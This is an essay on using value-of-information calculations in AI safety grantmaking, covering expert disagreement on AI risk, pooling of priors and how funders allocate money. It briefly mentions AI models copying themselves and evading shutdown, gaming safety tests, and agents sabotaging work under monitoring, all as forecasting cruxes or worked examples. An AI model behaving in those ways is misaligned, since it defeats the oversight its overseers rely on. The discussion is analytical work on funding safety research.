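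The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is an average over the results that a study might produce, and it accounts only for events that the analyst has listed in advance. That list can't include dangers nobody has thought of. Funders support exploratory safety research partly because it may reveal such dangers, so EVSI is likely to undervalue this research, by an amount that nobody can calculate.

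Carpenter and colleagues propose a systematic way to lengthen the list, based on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed and the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. One team would write AI scenarios in similar detail, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreading it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would then independently estimate each scenario's likelihood and damage, and the two groups would repeat the process.

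This would probably give funders a better list, and writing out the steps might also show that some frightening scenarios are implausible. Funders would still not know how much risk the list leaves out. The insurance exercise also asked mainly about losses, which are easier to estimate than the probability of something that has never happened. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* takes the simpler approach of including unknown dangers in one overall level of risk. That works for valuing a reduction in all human-caused risks together, but not for valuing a grant that addresses only one.

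### Are relative values enough?

A funder with a fixed budget for AI safety could reply that it only needs to rank grants by how much good they do per dollar, which doesn't require these absolute figures. Multiplying every grant's value by the same unknown number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Sempere tested how well people can make such comparisons. Six researchers who knew the field assessed the nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. They first compared pairs of grants in an app, then compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess, which they revised after an hour's discussion. Each spent about two to three hours in total.

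The researchers' own estimates were often inconsistent. Five people each estimated the value of nine grants by two methods, and in 19 of the 45 resulting pairs the 90% intervals did not overlap. Most of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant. They also disagreed about whether some grants had done harm, and the formula Sempere used to combine their answers did not work with negative estimates.

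The estimates were closer after the discussion. Sempere reports that all six final intervals for the GovAI grant overlapped, on a scale where the nine grants add up to about 100. But one interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000, so wide that it would overlap with almost any other, while another ran from −16 to 54. The six intervals shared only the values from 48 to 54. The participants were Sempere's friends and colleagues and had read a briefing that contained some of Sempere's opinions, so social pressure or a shared starting point may explain part of the agreement.

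A further objection is that the distributions had no clear meaning. Suppose a researcher thinks a line of work has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being valuable. The researcher could report a wide range with most of the probability near zero, or multiply the value in the good case by 0.2 and report a narrow range around the result. Sempere does not remember telling participants which to do. A VOI calculation requires the wide range, because the narrow one has already averaged away the uncertainty that research might resolve. It would be clearer to ask evaluators, before a grant is made, what they expect to think it was worth once the results are in. The spread of an evaluator's answers would show how much they expect to learn, which the calculation also requires.

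A similar difficulty with definitions arose in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which covered 50 people with experience in AI alignment or grantmaking. Respondents valued other achievements in units of one extra alignment researcher, which the median respondent considered worth $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. Their answers implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth only about $8.1 million. One commenter found this far too low, given the government's power over AI companies. Another thought "5%" was so badly defined that any clarification would change the answer wildly.

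Relative values work best when grants share later steps toward reducing risk. Two fellowships that both train technical researchers depend on the same unknown link between research and safety, so a funder can compare them by the number and quality of their graduates. A fellowship and a policy institute share far fewer of these steps, so a funder comparing them needs a view on how research and policy each reduce risk.

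For grants that do share a chain, relative values can support a VOI calculation without the funder having to put a dollar value on a catastrophe. Suppose a funder has $10 million for one of two fellowships. Fellowship A would produce 100 units of value, and B would produce either 60 or 160 with equal probability. The funder would choose B, for an expected 110 units. Knowing B's true value would raise this to 130, because the funder would switch to A if B's value were 60. The funder could therefore spend up to about $1.5 million of the budget on finding out B's value and still do as well as before.

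That calculation assumes the whole budget goes to one of the fellowships. If the funder might also spend the money on malaria nets, or keep it for later, it needs to know what a unit is worth compared with those uses. And if both fellowships might do harm, the funder also needs to know whether the higher-ranked one is better than funding neither, which a ranking can't show.

Rankings can also change with how much funders value future people. Sempere suggests that relative values may change less than absolute ones when people change their minds about what matters. This is true of grants that reduce the same harm, but AI safety funders also choose between grants that reduce different harms. Suppose one grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and another prevents AI-assisted attacks that would kill 10,000 people in expectation but could never threaten humanity's survival. If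 funders count only people alive now, the second grant is better, because it saves 10,000 lives in expectation and the first saves 8,200. If they also count 100 trillion future people, the first is about 10,000 times better.

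## Whose probabilities should the calculation use?

A VOI calculation starts from a prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence. In health, trials usually limit how far apart two analysts' priors can be. But informed people give estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and no trial can narrow that range. So a funder has to decide whose estimate to use, and that choice can determine whether a study is worth anything.

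### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

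Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the eight-week project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

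The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The table shows the median forecasts for this and for some broader outcomes.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, forecast at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
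| Existential catastrophe by 2100, forecast at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same group of outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Even the small changes in the first two rows had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Similar stubbornness occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that, among scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported a change in belief,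 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The gap overstates how much experts generally disagree. The institute chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and looked for concerned participants likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, whereas the medians for extinction in the earlier tournament differed by a factor of eight. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. A funder that treated their median as independent support for its own view would count some of its own judgement twice.

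### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how the answer would affect a typical pair of opponents. The concerned member put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and would raise this to 30.5% if the evaluators found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they did not. The sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and would barely change that estimate either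 way. On average, the answer would close about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point, mostly because the concerned person would slightly lower their estimate if the evaluators found nothing.

The figure for the best of 250 ideas is only 5%, partly because of a mathematical limit. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot, if they are consistent, expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The questions also cover only the first few years of a period that runs to 2100.

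At least one question already appears to have an answer, namely whether AI would be responsible, by 2030, for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The project left the final ruling to a panel. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave such a solution a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, so it would have surprised both groups, but it would hardly have changed their minds about catastrophe. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75%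 if it did not, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

### Can track records pick a winner?

A funder might trust whichever group predicts better. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought the sceptics deserved more trust. The commenter reasoned that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions, and that safety researchers have more reason to be biased because their work is enormously important if they are right.

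The tournament's first results give this argument little support. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been answered, and the superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave it 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. A funder therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to choose between 20% and 0.12%.

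Experts and superforecasters have both since come to expect more from AI. In a separate panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century.

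Forecasters can agree about when AI will reach a given capability and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant areas by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

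### A study that neither camp would buy

A simple example shows how such a disagreement affects the value of research. Suppose a safety grant yields 100 units of value if the risk from AI is serious and nothing otherwise, while an alternative use of the money yields 10 units for certain. The grant is better if the chance that the risk is serious is above 10%. A concerned camp that puts this chance at 50% would make the grant, while a sceptical camp that puts it at 1% would choose the alternative.

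With perfect information, the concerned camp would switch to the alternative in the half of cases where the risk is not serious, gaining 10 units each time, so its EVPI is 5. The sceptical camp would switch to the grant in the 1% of cases where the risk is serious, gaining 90 units each time, so its EVPI is 0.9. EVPI peaks at 9 for someone with a prior of 10%, who is indifferent between the options.

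Suppose a proposed study would give the right answer 75% of the time, whichever answer is true. If it finds that the risk is serious, the sceptics' probability rises from 1% to 2.9%, still too low for them to make the grant. If it finds the opposite, the concerned camp's probability falls from 50% to 25%, still high enough to make it. Neither camp would change its choice after either result, so the study's EVSI is zero for both. The study has value only for people with priors between about 3.6% and 25%.

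A funder that wanted to respect both views could combine them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is a common method. The camps' odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 9.95, or a probability of 9.1%. The table compares this prior with others, including the ordinary average of the two camps' probabilities. It also includes a better study, which is right 95% of the time.

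| Chance that the risk is serious | Best choice now | EVPI | EVSI, study right 75% of the time | EVSI, study right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sceptical camp) | Alternative | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 9.1% (geometric mean of odds) | Alternative | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 10% (tie) | Either | 9.0 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 25.5% (ordinary average) | Safety grant | 7.5 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 50% (concerned camp) | Safety grant | 5.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

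At 9.1%, the weaker study is worth 3.9 units, although neither camp would pay anything for it.

These results depend on the stakes as well as the priors. If the grant would yield 10,000 units when the risk is serious, even the sceptics would make it, and no result from the weaker study would stop them. Several sceptics in the 2023 project took a similar view of policy. One thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. Disagreement about the probability matters to a funder only when the camps would choose differently, or when a study could change one camp's choice.

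### Whose 3.9 units?

The figure is correct for a funder whose own probability is 9.1%. Such a funder would make the grant if the study found that the risk was serious, and otherwise choose the alternative. But each camp expects that plan to do worse than its own preferred choice. The plan is worth 42.5 units by the concerned camp's probabilities, 7.5 fewer than making the grant without the study, and 8.2 units by the sceptics', 1.8 fewer than choosing the alternative without it.

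The study looks better as a compromise. If the camps share a fund that will otherwise choose the alternative, the concerned camp values the study at 32.5 units, because it creates a chance that the fund will make the grant. The sceptics expect to lose 1.8 units. The concerned camp could offer them something in return that leaves both camps better off by their own estimates. The possibility of such a bargain gives a funder a reason to buy the study, but the figure of 3.9 does not measure what either camp would gain from it.

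The same difficulty affects the estimate that the METR question would close 5% of the gap. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a probability that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities. The concerned member of the pair said 31.5% and the sceptic said 15%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 22%. By the concerned person's probability, the expected narrowing is zero, because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. By the sceptic's probability, it is about 1.8 percentage points. The published figure of about one point is neither person's expectation.

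The pooling method also matters. With an ordinary average, the combined prior in the example is 25.5%, so the funder would make the grant immediately and the weaker study would be worth nothing. The 2023 project's final medians, 20% and 0.12%, combine to 10.1% with an ordinary average but 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds.

Each method has a sensible argument for it. The ordinary average is right for a funder that thinks one camp has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether the funder pools the probabilities before or after updating on a study's results, provided everyone agrees how reliable the study is. With the ordinary average, the two answers can differ. In the example, a finding of serious risk would raise the pooled prior of 25.5% to 51%, but averaging the camps' updated probabilities would give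 39%.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme forecasts. One sceptic in the project put the risk at 0.0000001%. Pooling that with a concerned participant's 30% gives about 0.002%, while the ordinary average would be 15%. A funder using the geometric mean would therefore almost ignore the concerned participant's forecast.

Some evidence suggests that pooling improves forecasts. In the tournament, the participants' median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But that result is for the median of a large group on short-term questions with known outcomes. It gives little guidance on how to combine the forecasts of two separate camps, where the pooled figure may be one that almost nobody holds.

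### Disagreeing about what the evidence would show

In the example, the camps disagree about the risk but agree that the study is right 75% of the time. More research can overcome this kind of disagreement. If three independent studies all found that the risk was serious, the sceptics' probability would rise from 1% to 21%, and both camps would make the grant. A single study that was right 95% of the time would also have some value for each camp.

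The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior must agree once their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* questions how far the theorem applies in practice, noting that lasting disagreement could come from different priors. The theorem describes ideal reasoners, so it can't show which camp has made a mistake.

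Disagreement about what a result would mean is harder to deal with. The 2023 participants considered how their worry about catastrophe would change if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four would not change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. The concerned group also split, with five becoming more worried and six less.

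Another question was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. For one pair of opponents, the answer would probably widen the gap between their estimates from 30 points to about 33. The concerned member's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if this happened and rise to about 34% if it did not, while the sceptic's would not change in either case.

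If someone thinks a study's results would look the same whether or not the risk was serious, its EVSI is zero for them at any prior, and making the study larger does not help. Someone who trusts the method may value the same study highly. Before paying for it, a funder would do better to ask both groups what each result would lead them to believe, and to change the design if their answers differ. METR (2025) did something like this with the Forecasting Research Institute, because METR had found significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research would imply. In a pilot survey, they asked eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if evaluators obtained various hypothetical results.

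The answers to such questions may not be stable. The 2023 participants considered the possibility that AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was initially 25%. Assuming the disasters happened, their median was 37% in a forecast that took about ten minutes, but 17% when they spent about an hour on the same question. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

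### Using a range instead of one number

A funder could use imprecise probabilities, representing its beliefs as a set of values, such as everything from 1% to 50%, rather than a single probability. This is more honest when the funder has no good reason to prefer one value. In the example, the grant is then worth between 1 and 50 units, and the alternative is worth 10.

VOI also becomes a range, with EVPI running from 0.9 to 9 and the weaker study's EVSI from 0 to 4.5. That EVSI is zero at both ends of the prior's range and positive only in the middle, so an analyst who checked only the ends would miss every case in which the study is useful.

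The funder also needs a rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities. A cautious rule is to pick the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest, which here is the alternative. But this rule can make information seem harmful. With a single prior, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, since the decision-maker can still make the choice they would have made without it. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) showed that this guarantee can fail for someone who uses a set of probabilities and the cautious rule.

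Suppose a safety method has exactly a 50% chance of working, and a grant to develop it yields 100 units if it works and nothing otherwise. The grant's expected value is 50 units, so the funder prefers it to a guaranteed 10. Researchers then offer a free test of the method. If the test is sound, the method passes exactly when it works, but if AI models can game the test, the method passes exactly when it does not work. The funder thinks the chance that the test is sound could be anything from 5% to 95%, and that the test's soundness is independent of whether the method works.

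If the method passes, the chance that it works is the same as the chance that the test is sound, so it could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If it fails, the range is the same. Either result therefore turns a precise 50% into this wide range, an effect known as dilation. In the worst case the grant is then worth only 5 units, so the cautious funder switches to the sure 10. The funder can foresee before the test that it will give up a grant worth 50 units whatever the result, so it would pay up to 40 units to avoid seeing the result, even though the test is free.

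Such a funder could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to make the grant regardless of the result, but it would then have to keep to that plan even if its own rule favored the opposite after the test. It could instead use a less cautious rule that permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. That rule permits the grant both before and after the test, but it also permits the alternative, so it often gives no recommendation.

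### Separate answers or the funder's own

Calculating VOI separately for each camp avoids both pooling and worst-case rules. A study that is worth more than its cost to every camp is an easy choice. In the example, both camps would gain from the 95% study if it cost 0.3 units, but only the concerned camp would want it at 1 unit, and the separate calculations would not settle whether to fund it. They also leave out people with intermediate views, who may value a study more than either camp does. A funder could reduce that problem by reporting VOI over a full range of priors and marking where the best choice changes.

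The other option is for the funder to use its own prior. This gives one consistent answer, and free information can never seem harmful. It also suits a private foundation, which has to act on its own judgement anyway. The funder can still consider other people's views when forming its prior, but it can't claim that the result should persuade someone with a different prior. It also has to accept large changes in its research priorities when it changes its mind. In the example, the study that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing at a prior of 25% and 1.5 units at 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe moved by the same five percentage points in two months.

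## Which funding decision would the information change?

Even after settling on a prior, a funder needs to identify a decision that the information could change. NICE names the options before it evaluates a drug, and GiveWell compares each programme with a funding bar. AI safety funders mostly consider one grant at a time, and their options keep changing as new proposals arrive and their own staff think of others.

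### How funders choose AI safety grants

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, describes three routes to a grant. Some people apply. Coefficient renews some existing grants, often for much more money. In other cases staff notice a gap, recruit a founder and help set up a new organisation. Coefficient has been doing more of this last kind of work. In January 2026 it closed its call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps, according to its *Request for Proposals*. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found AI safety organisations.

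Grantmakers also change what existing organisations do. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient, gives an example. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, start a fellowship. The institute had already considered the idea, and the advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

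Even funders that publish a list of topics do not treat the list as complete. Schmidt Sciences welcomes proposals outside the questions listed in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The AI company Thinking Machines Lab calls its list of research directions "non-exhaustive on purpose" in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Evaluators on Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors fund projects together, can recommend any organisation in the world, whether or not it has applied.

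Funders can also make decisions at any time. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a $10 million call for projects, Astralis Foundation promises to assess applications as they arrive and aims to decide within eight weeks. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

The table gives the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s estimates for seven funders. They cover only AI safety.

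| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
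| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 |

The 2025 estimate for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because the estimate includes policy grants. Together, the seven funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025.

Few of these decisions involve an explicit calculation. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, but use rough calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass.

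### When the list of options is open

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is calculated for a fixed list of options. Suppose a funder can give $5 million to project A, which is worth 100 units for certain, or to project B, which is equally likely to be worth 60 or 130. B averages 95, so the funder would choose A. Knowing B's value in advance would let the funder switch to B when it is worth 130. This would raise the expected value of the grant from 100 to 115, so EVPI is 15 units.

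If a third proposal worth 125 units arrives the following week, the funder would choose it without any research, and knowing B's value would then add only 2.5 units. An estimate made before the proposal arrived could therefore be six times the correct figure.

Research can also add an option. Suppose that investigating B would show why it might fail, and the funder could then commission a corrected version worth 140 units. The funder would get 130 in the good case and 140 in the bad one, an average of 135, so the information is worth 35 units, more than double the EVPI for A and B alone. A health agency choosing from a fixed list can reject any study that costs more than the EVPI. An AI safety funder can't safely do that, because the study might suggest something better to fund.

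Adding "keep looking" to the list, and valuing it at what the funder's money usually achieves, would deal with the third proposal. GiveWell's funding bar serves this purpose. Coefficient's bar for global health is that each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. Coefficient does not use this figure for AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours. No bar would help much with the corrected version of B, because the value of that version depends on what the research finds.

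Sometimes a funder pays for research because it does not yet know what other work to fund. In 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI policy. It was unsure, for example, whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring countries with weaker safety standards. It therefore supported research into which goals would help. The results could change many later grants, but nobody could have named those grants in advance.

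### Moving part of a budget

A finding may also change a programme's budget without ending the programme. The information is then usually less valuable than it would be for an all-or-nothing choice, because a funder that divides its money has already protected itself against being wrong.

Suppose a funder has $20 million for two research programmes, and each programme's value grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money produces twice the value. With x and y as the two budgets in millions of dollars, the total value is

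V = a√x + b√y

where a is 10, and b is 5 or 15 with equal probability. Without more information the funder would give each programme $10 million, for an expected 63.2 units. If it knew b, it would give the second programme $4 million in the bad case and about $13.8 million in the good one, for an average of 65.3 units. Perfect information is worth about $1.2 million of the budget. If the funder had to give all the money to one programme, the same information would be worth $7.2 million.

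The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) already collects some of the inputs for a value-of-information calculation. Each of its evaluators estimates how much good further money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm allocates money by following each evaluator's judgements in turn. The fund could change one evaluator's figures to reflect a possible finding, run the algorithm again and see which grants grow and which shrink. This would show where the money for a larger grant comes from, which a calculation for a single grant leaves out.

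### What a week of a grantmaker's time costs

Coefficient is short of staff. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. FAR.AI has a similar shortage on a smaller scale. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it can't evaluate more.

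Muehlhauser was recruiting, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Alexander has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

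Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still be short of money for four reasons:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient.
- Its extra work would be useful but falls below Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more money, and Coefficient can't check every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for staff to investigate a renewal.

Only the last two reasons concern staff time. Muehlhauser also explained that creating a new organisation takes much more time and knowledge than responding to applications. The shortage of staff time therefore seems real, but worse for creating organisations than for giving more to those Coefficient already knows.

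A VOI calculation should include the cost of this time. Suppose a grantmaker directs $30 million over 46 working weeks, or about $650,000 a week. A week spent on something else delays that amount by a year. If safety spending loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the rate in the research-year models, the week costs about $130,000. A $50,000 study that takes two weeks to commission and interpret would then cost about $310,000 in total.

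That price is probably too high for most weeks, since a sensible grantmaker would put off the least valuable work first. The bulletin's figures also imply only about $14 million per staff member at Coefficient, which would lower the price to about $62,000 a week. Either amount could still exceed the cost of a small study.

Research can also save time. A two-week study of fellowships would save as much time as it took if it answered a question that would otherwise take half a day in each of 20 grant investigations. Some funders can hire help. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, or $20,000 for every $1 million. This may be a good fee for judging an application, but it would not pay for the months of work needed to find a founder.

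### Two years instead of ten

GiveWell's imaginary $2 million study was worth about 12 times as much as cash because a good result would influence ten years of funding. If it influenced only two years, the calculation would be

0.30 × $10 million × (11 − 10) × 1.89 / $2 million ≈ 2.8

The study is now worth about 3 times as much as cash, but it has to beat 10x. With the other inputs unchanged, it would have to influence funding for about eight years to exceed that threshold. If the result also arrived a year late and could affect only the second year's funding, the multiple would fall from about 3 to 1.4.

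Two years may be realistic for some AI safety research. A method that detects deception in this year's models may fail on next year's, so a study can be out of date before funders act on it. Funders also expect their opportunities to change. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, though it considers most of its work worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

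Waiting for information can also remove an option. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly. In such a case, a study is worth doing only if its value exceeds its price plus the expected loss from the applicants taking other jobs.

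Larger budgets in later years have the opposite effect. The table repeats the GiveWell calculation for a result that redirects $10 million every year, and for one that redirects $10 million in the first year and twice as much in each year after that.

| Years of influence | Same amount every year | Amount doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8x cash | 4.2x cash |
| 3 | 4.2x cash | 9.5x cash |
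| 4 | 5.4x cash | 19.8x cash |

If budgets keep doubling, the study is worth buying if its finding still matters in the fourth year. An early finding about which training programmes produce good researchers might last that long, but a test of one model's behaviour probably would not. Both the 11x and the 10x also depend on funders being able to give away much more money without moving on to weaker projects.

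AI safety budgets could grow that fast. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once both companies are public. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

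But much of this money depends on the valuations of AI companies. One commenter on Chen's question about an 80% fall within two years reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient's main donor, are also heavily exposed. A crash might also slow AI progress, so findings could stay useful for longer but influence less money. An analyst should therefore estimate the budget and how long findings would stay useful together for each scenario, instead of multiplying an average budget by an average number of years.

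### How funders judge information value informally

Some funders consider the value of information without calculating it. *Our grantmaking process* lists it among the criteria of the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, because some grants explore new areas and can inform later grants by the fund and others. Its example is Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund's team was the first to support these videos, through the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders doubted the value of public communication outside papers and technical blog posts. The team made the first grant partly to learn whether the approach could work, and later continued the funding.

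This was a good candidate for VOI analysis because the first grant could inform a clear later choice about whether to renew. But the fund does not explain what result would have made it stop, and it chose as its example a grant it considers one of its best. The example shows that the fund thinks about learning, but not how often learning changes its decisions.

The fund's voting system offers a simpler test of whether more advice could change a decision. Managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average is above a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. If four managers' scores average 1.5, even a +5 from a fifth would raise the average only to 2.2. Asking the fifth manager is therefore worthless unless they might persuade the others to change their scores. If the first four scores average 2.25, a fifth score above 3.5 would take the application past a threshold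 of 2.5.

One grantmaker whom 80,000 Hours interviewed looks for whatever information might lead to a "no" the fastest. This is a sensible way to save time. Suppose a one-hour call to a former colleague has a 30% chance of ruling out an applicant, and a ten-hour technical review has a 50% chance. Starting with the call takes eight hours on average, compared with ten and a half for starting with the review. The order does not affect which applicants pass both checks, so the grantmaker doesn't lose any good grants by making the call first.

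### Writing the rule before the study

A funder can also create a decision for a study to inform by writing down, before it pays for the study, which findings would lead it to move money, how much it would move, and from where. GiveWell did something similar when it worked out what increase in vaccination would make New Incentives worth more funding. AI safety grantmakers sometimes do this for individual grants by promising more money if the grantee reaches certain milestones.

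Suppose a funder spends $20 million a year on methods for monitoring AI agents. It could pay an independent team $1 million for a six-month test of whether the best methods catch agents that try to sabotage their work. The rule would require the team to use the newest models available when testing starts and would set a maximum rate of false alarms. The table shows the value of another dollar for monitoring relative to a dollar for the funder's other safety research.

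| Sabotage attempts caught | Probability | Change to annual budgets | Value of another dollar for monitoring | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 25% | Move $10 million to monitoring from interpretability research | $1.30 | $3 million |
| 50% to 80% | 45% | None | $1.00 | $0 |
| Less than 50% | 30% | Move $15 million from monitoring to research on restricting what agents can access | $0.75 | $3.75 million |

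Before the test, another dollar for monitoring is worth $1 on average, so the funder has no reason to change the budget. The expected gain from the test is 0.25 × $3 million + 0.30 × $3.75 million, or about $1.9 million a year. Over two annual budgets, discounted at 4%, the gain is $3.5 million. The test costs $1 million plus four weeks of a grantmaker's time at $130,000 a week, or about $1.5 million in total. The expected net benefit of sampling is therefore about $2 million. The funder needs only probabilities and relative values, as in the choice between two fellowships.

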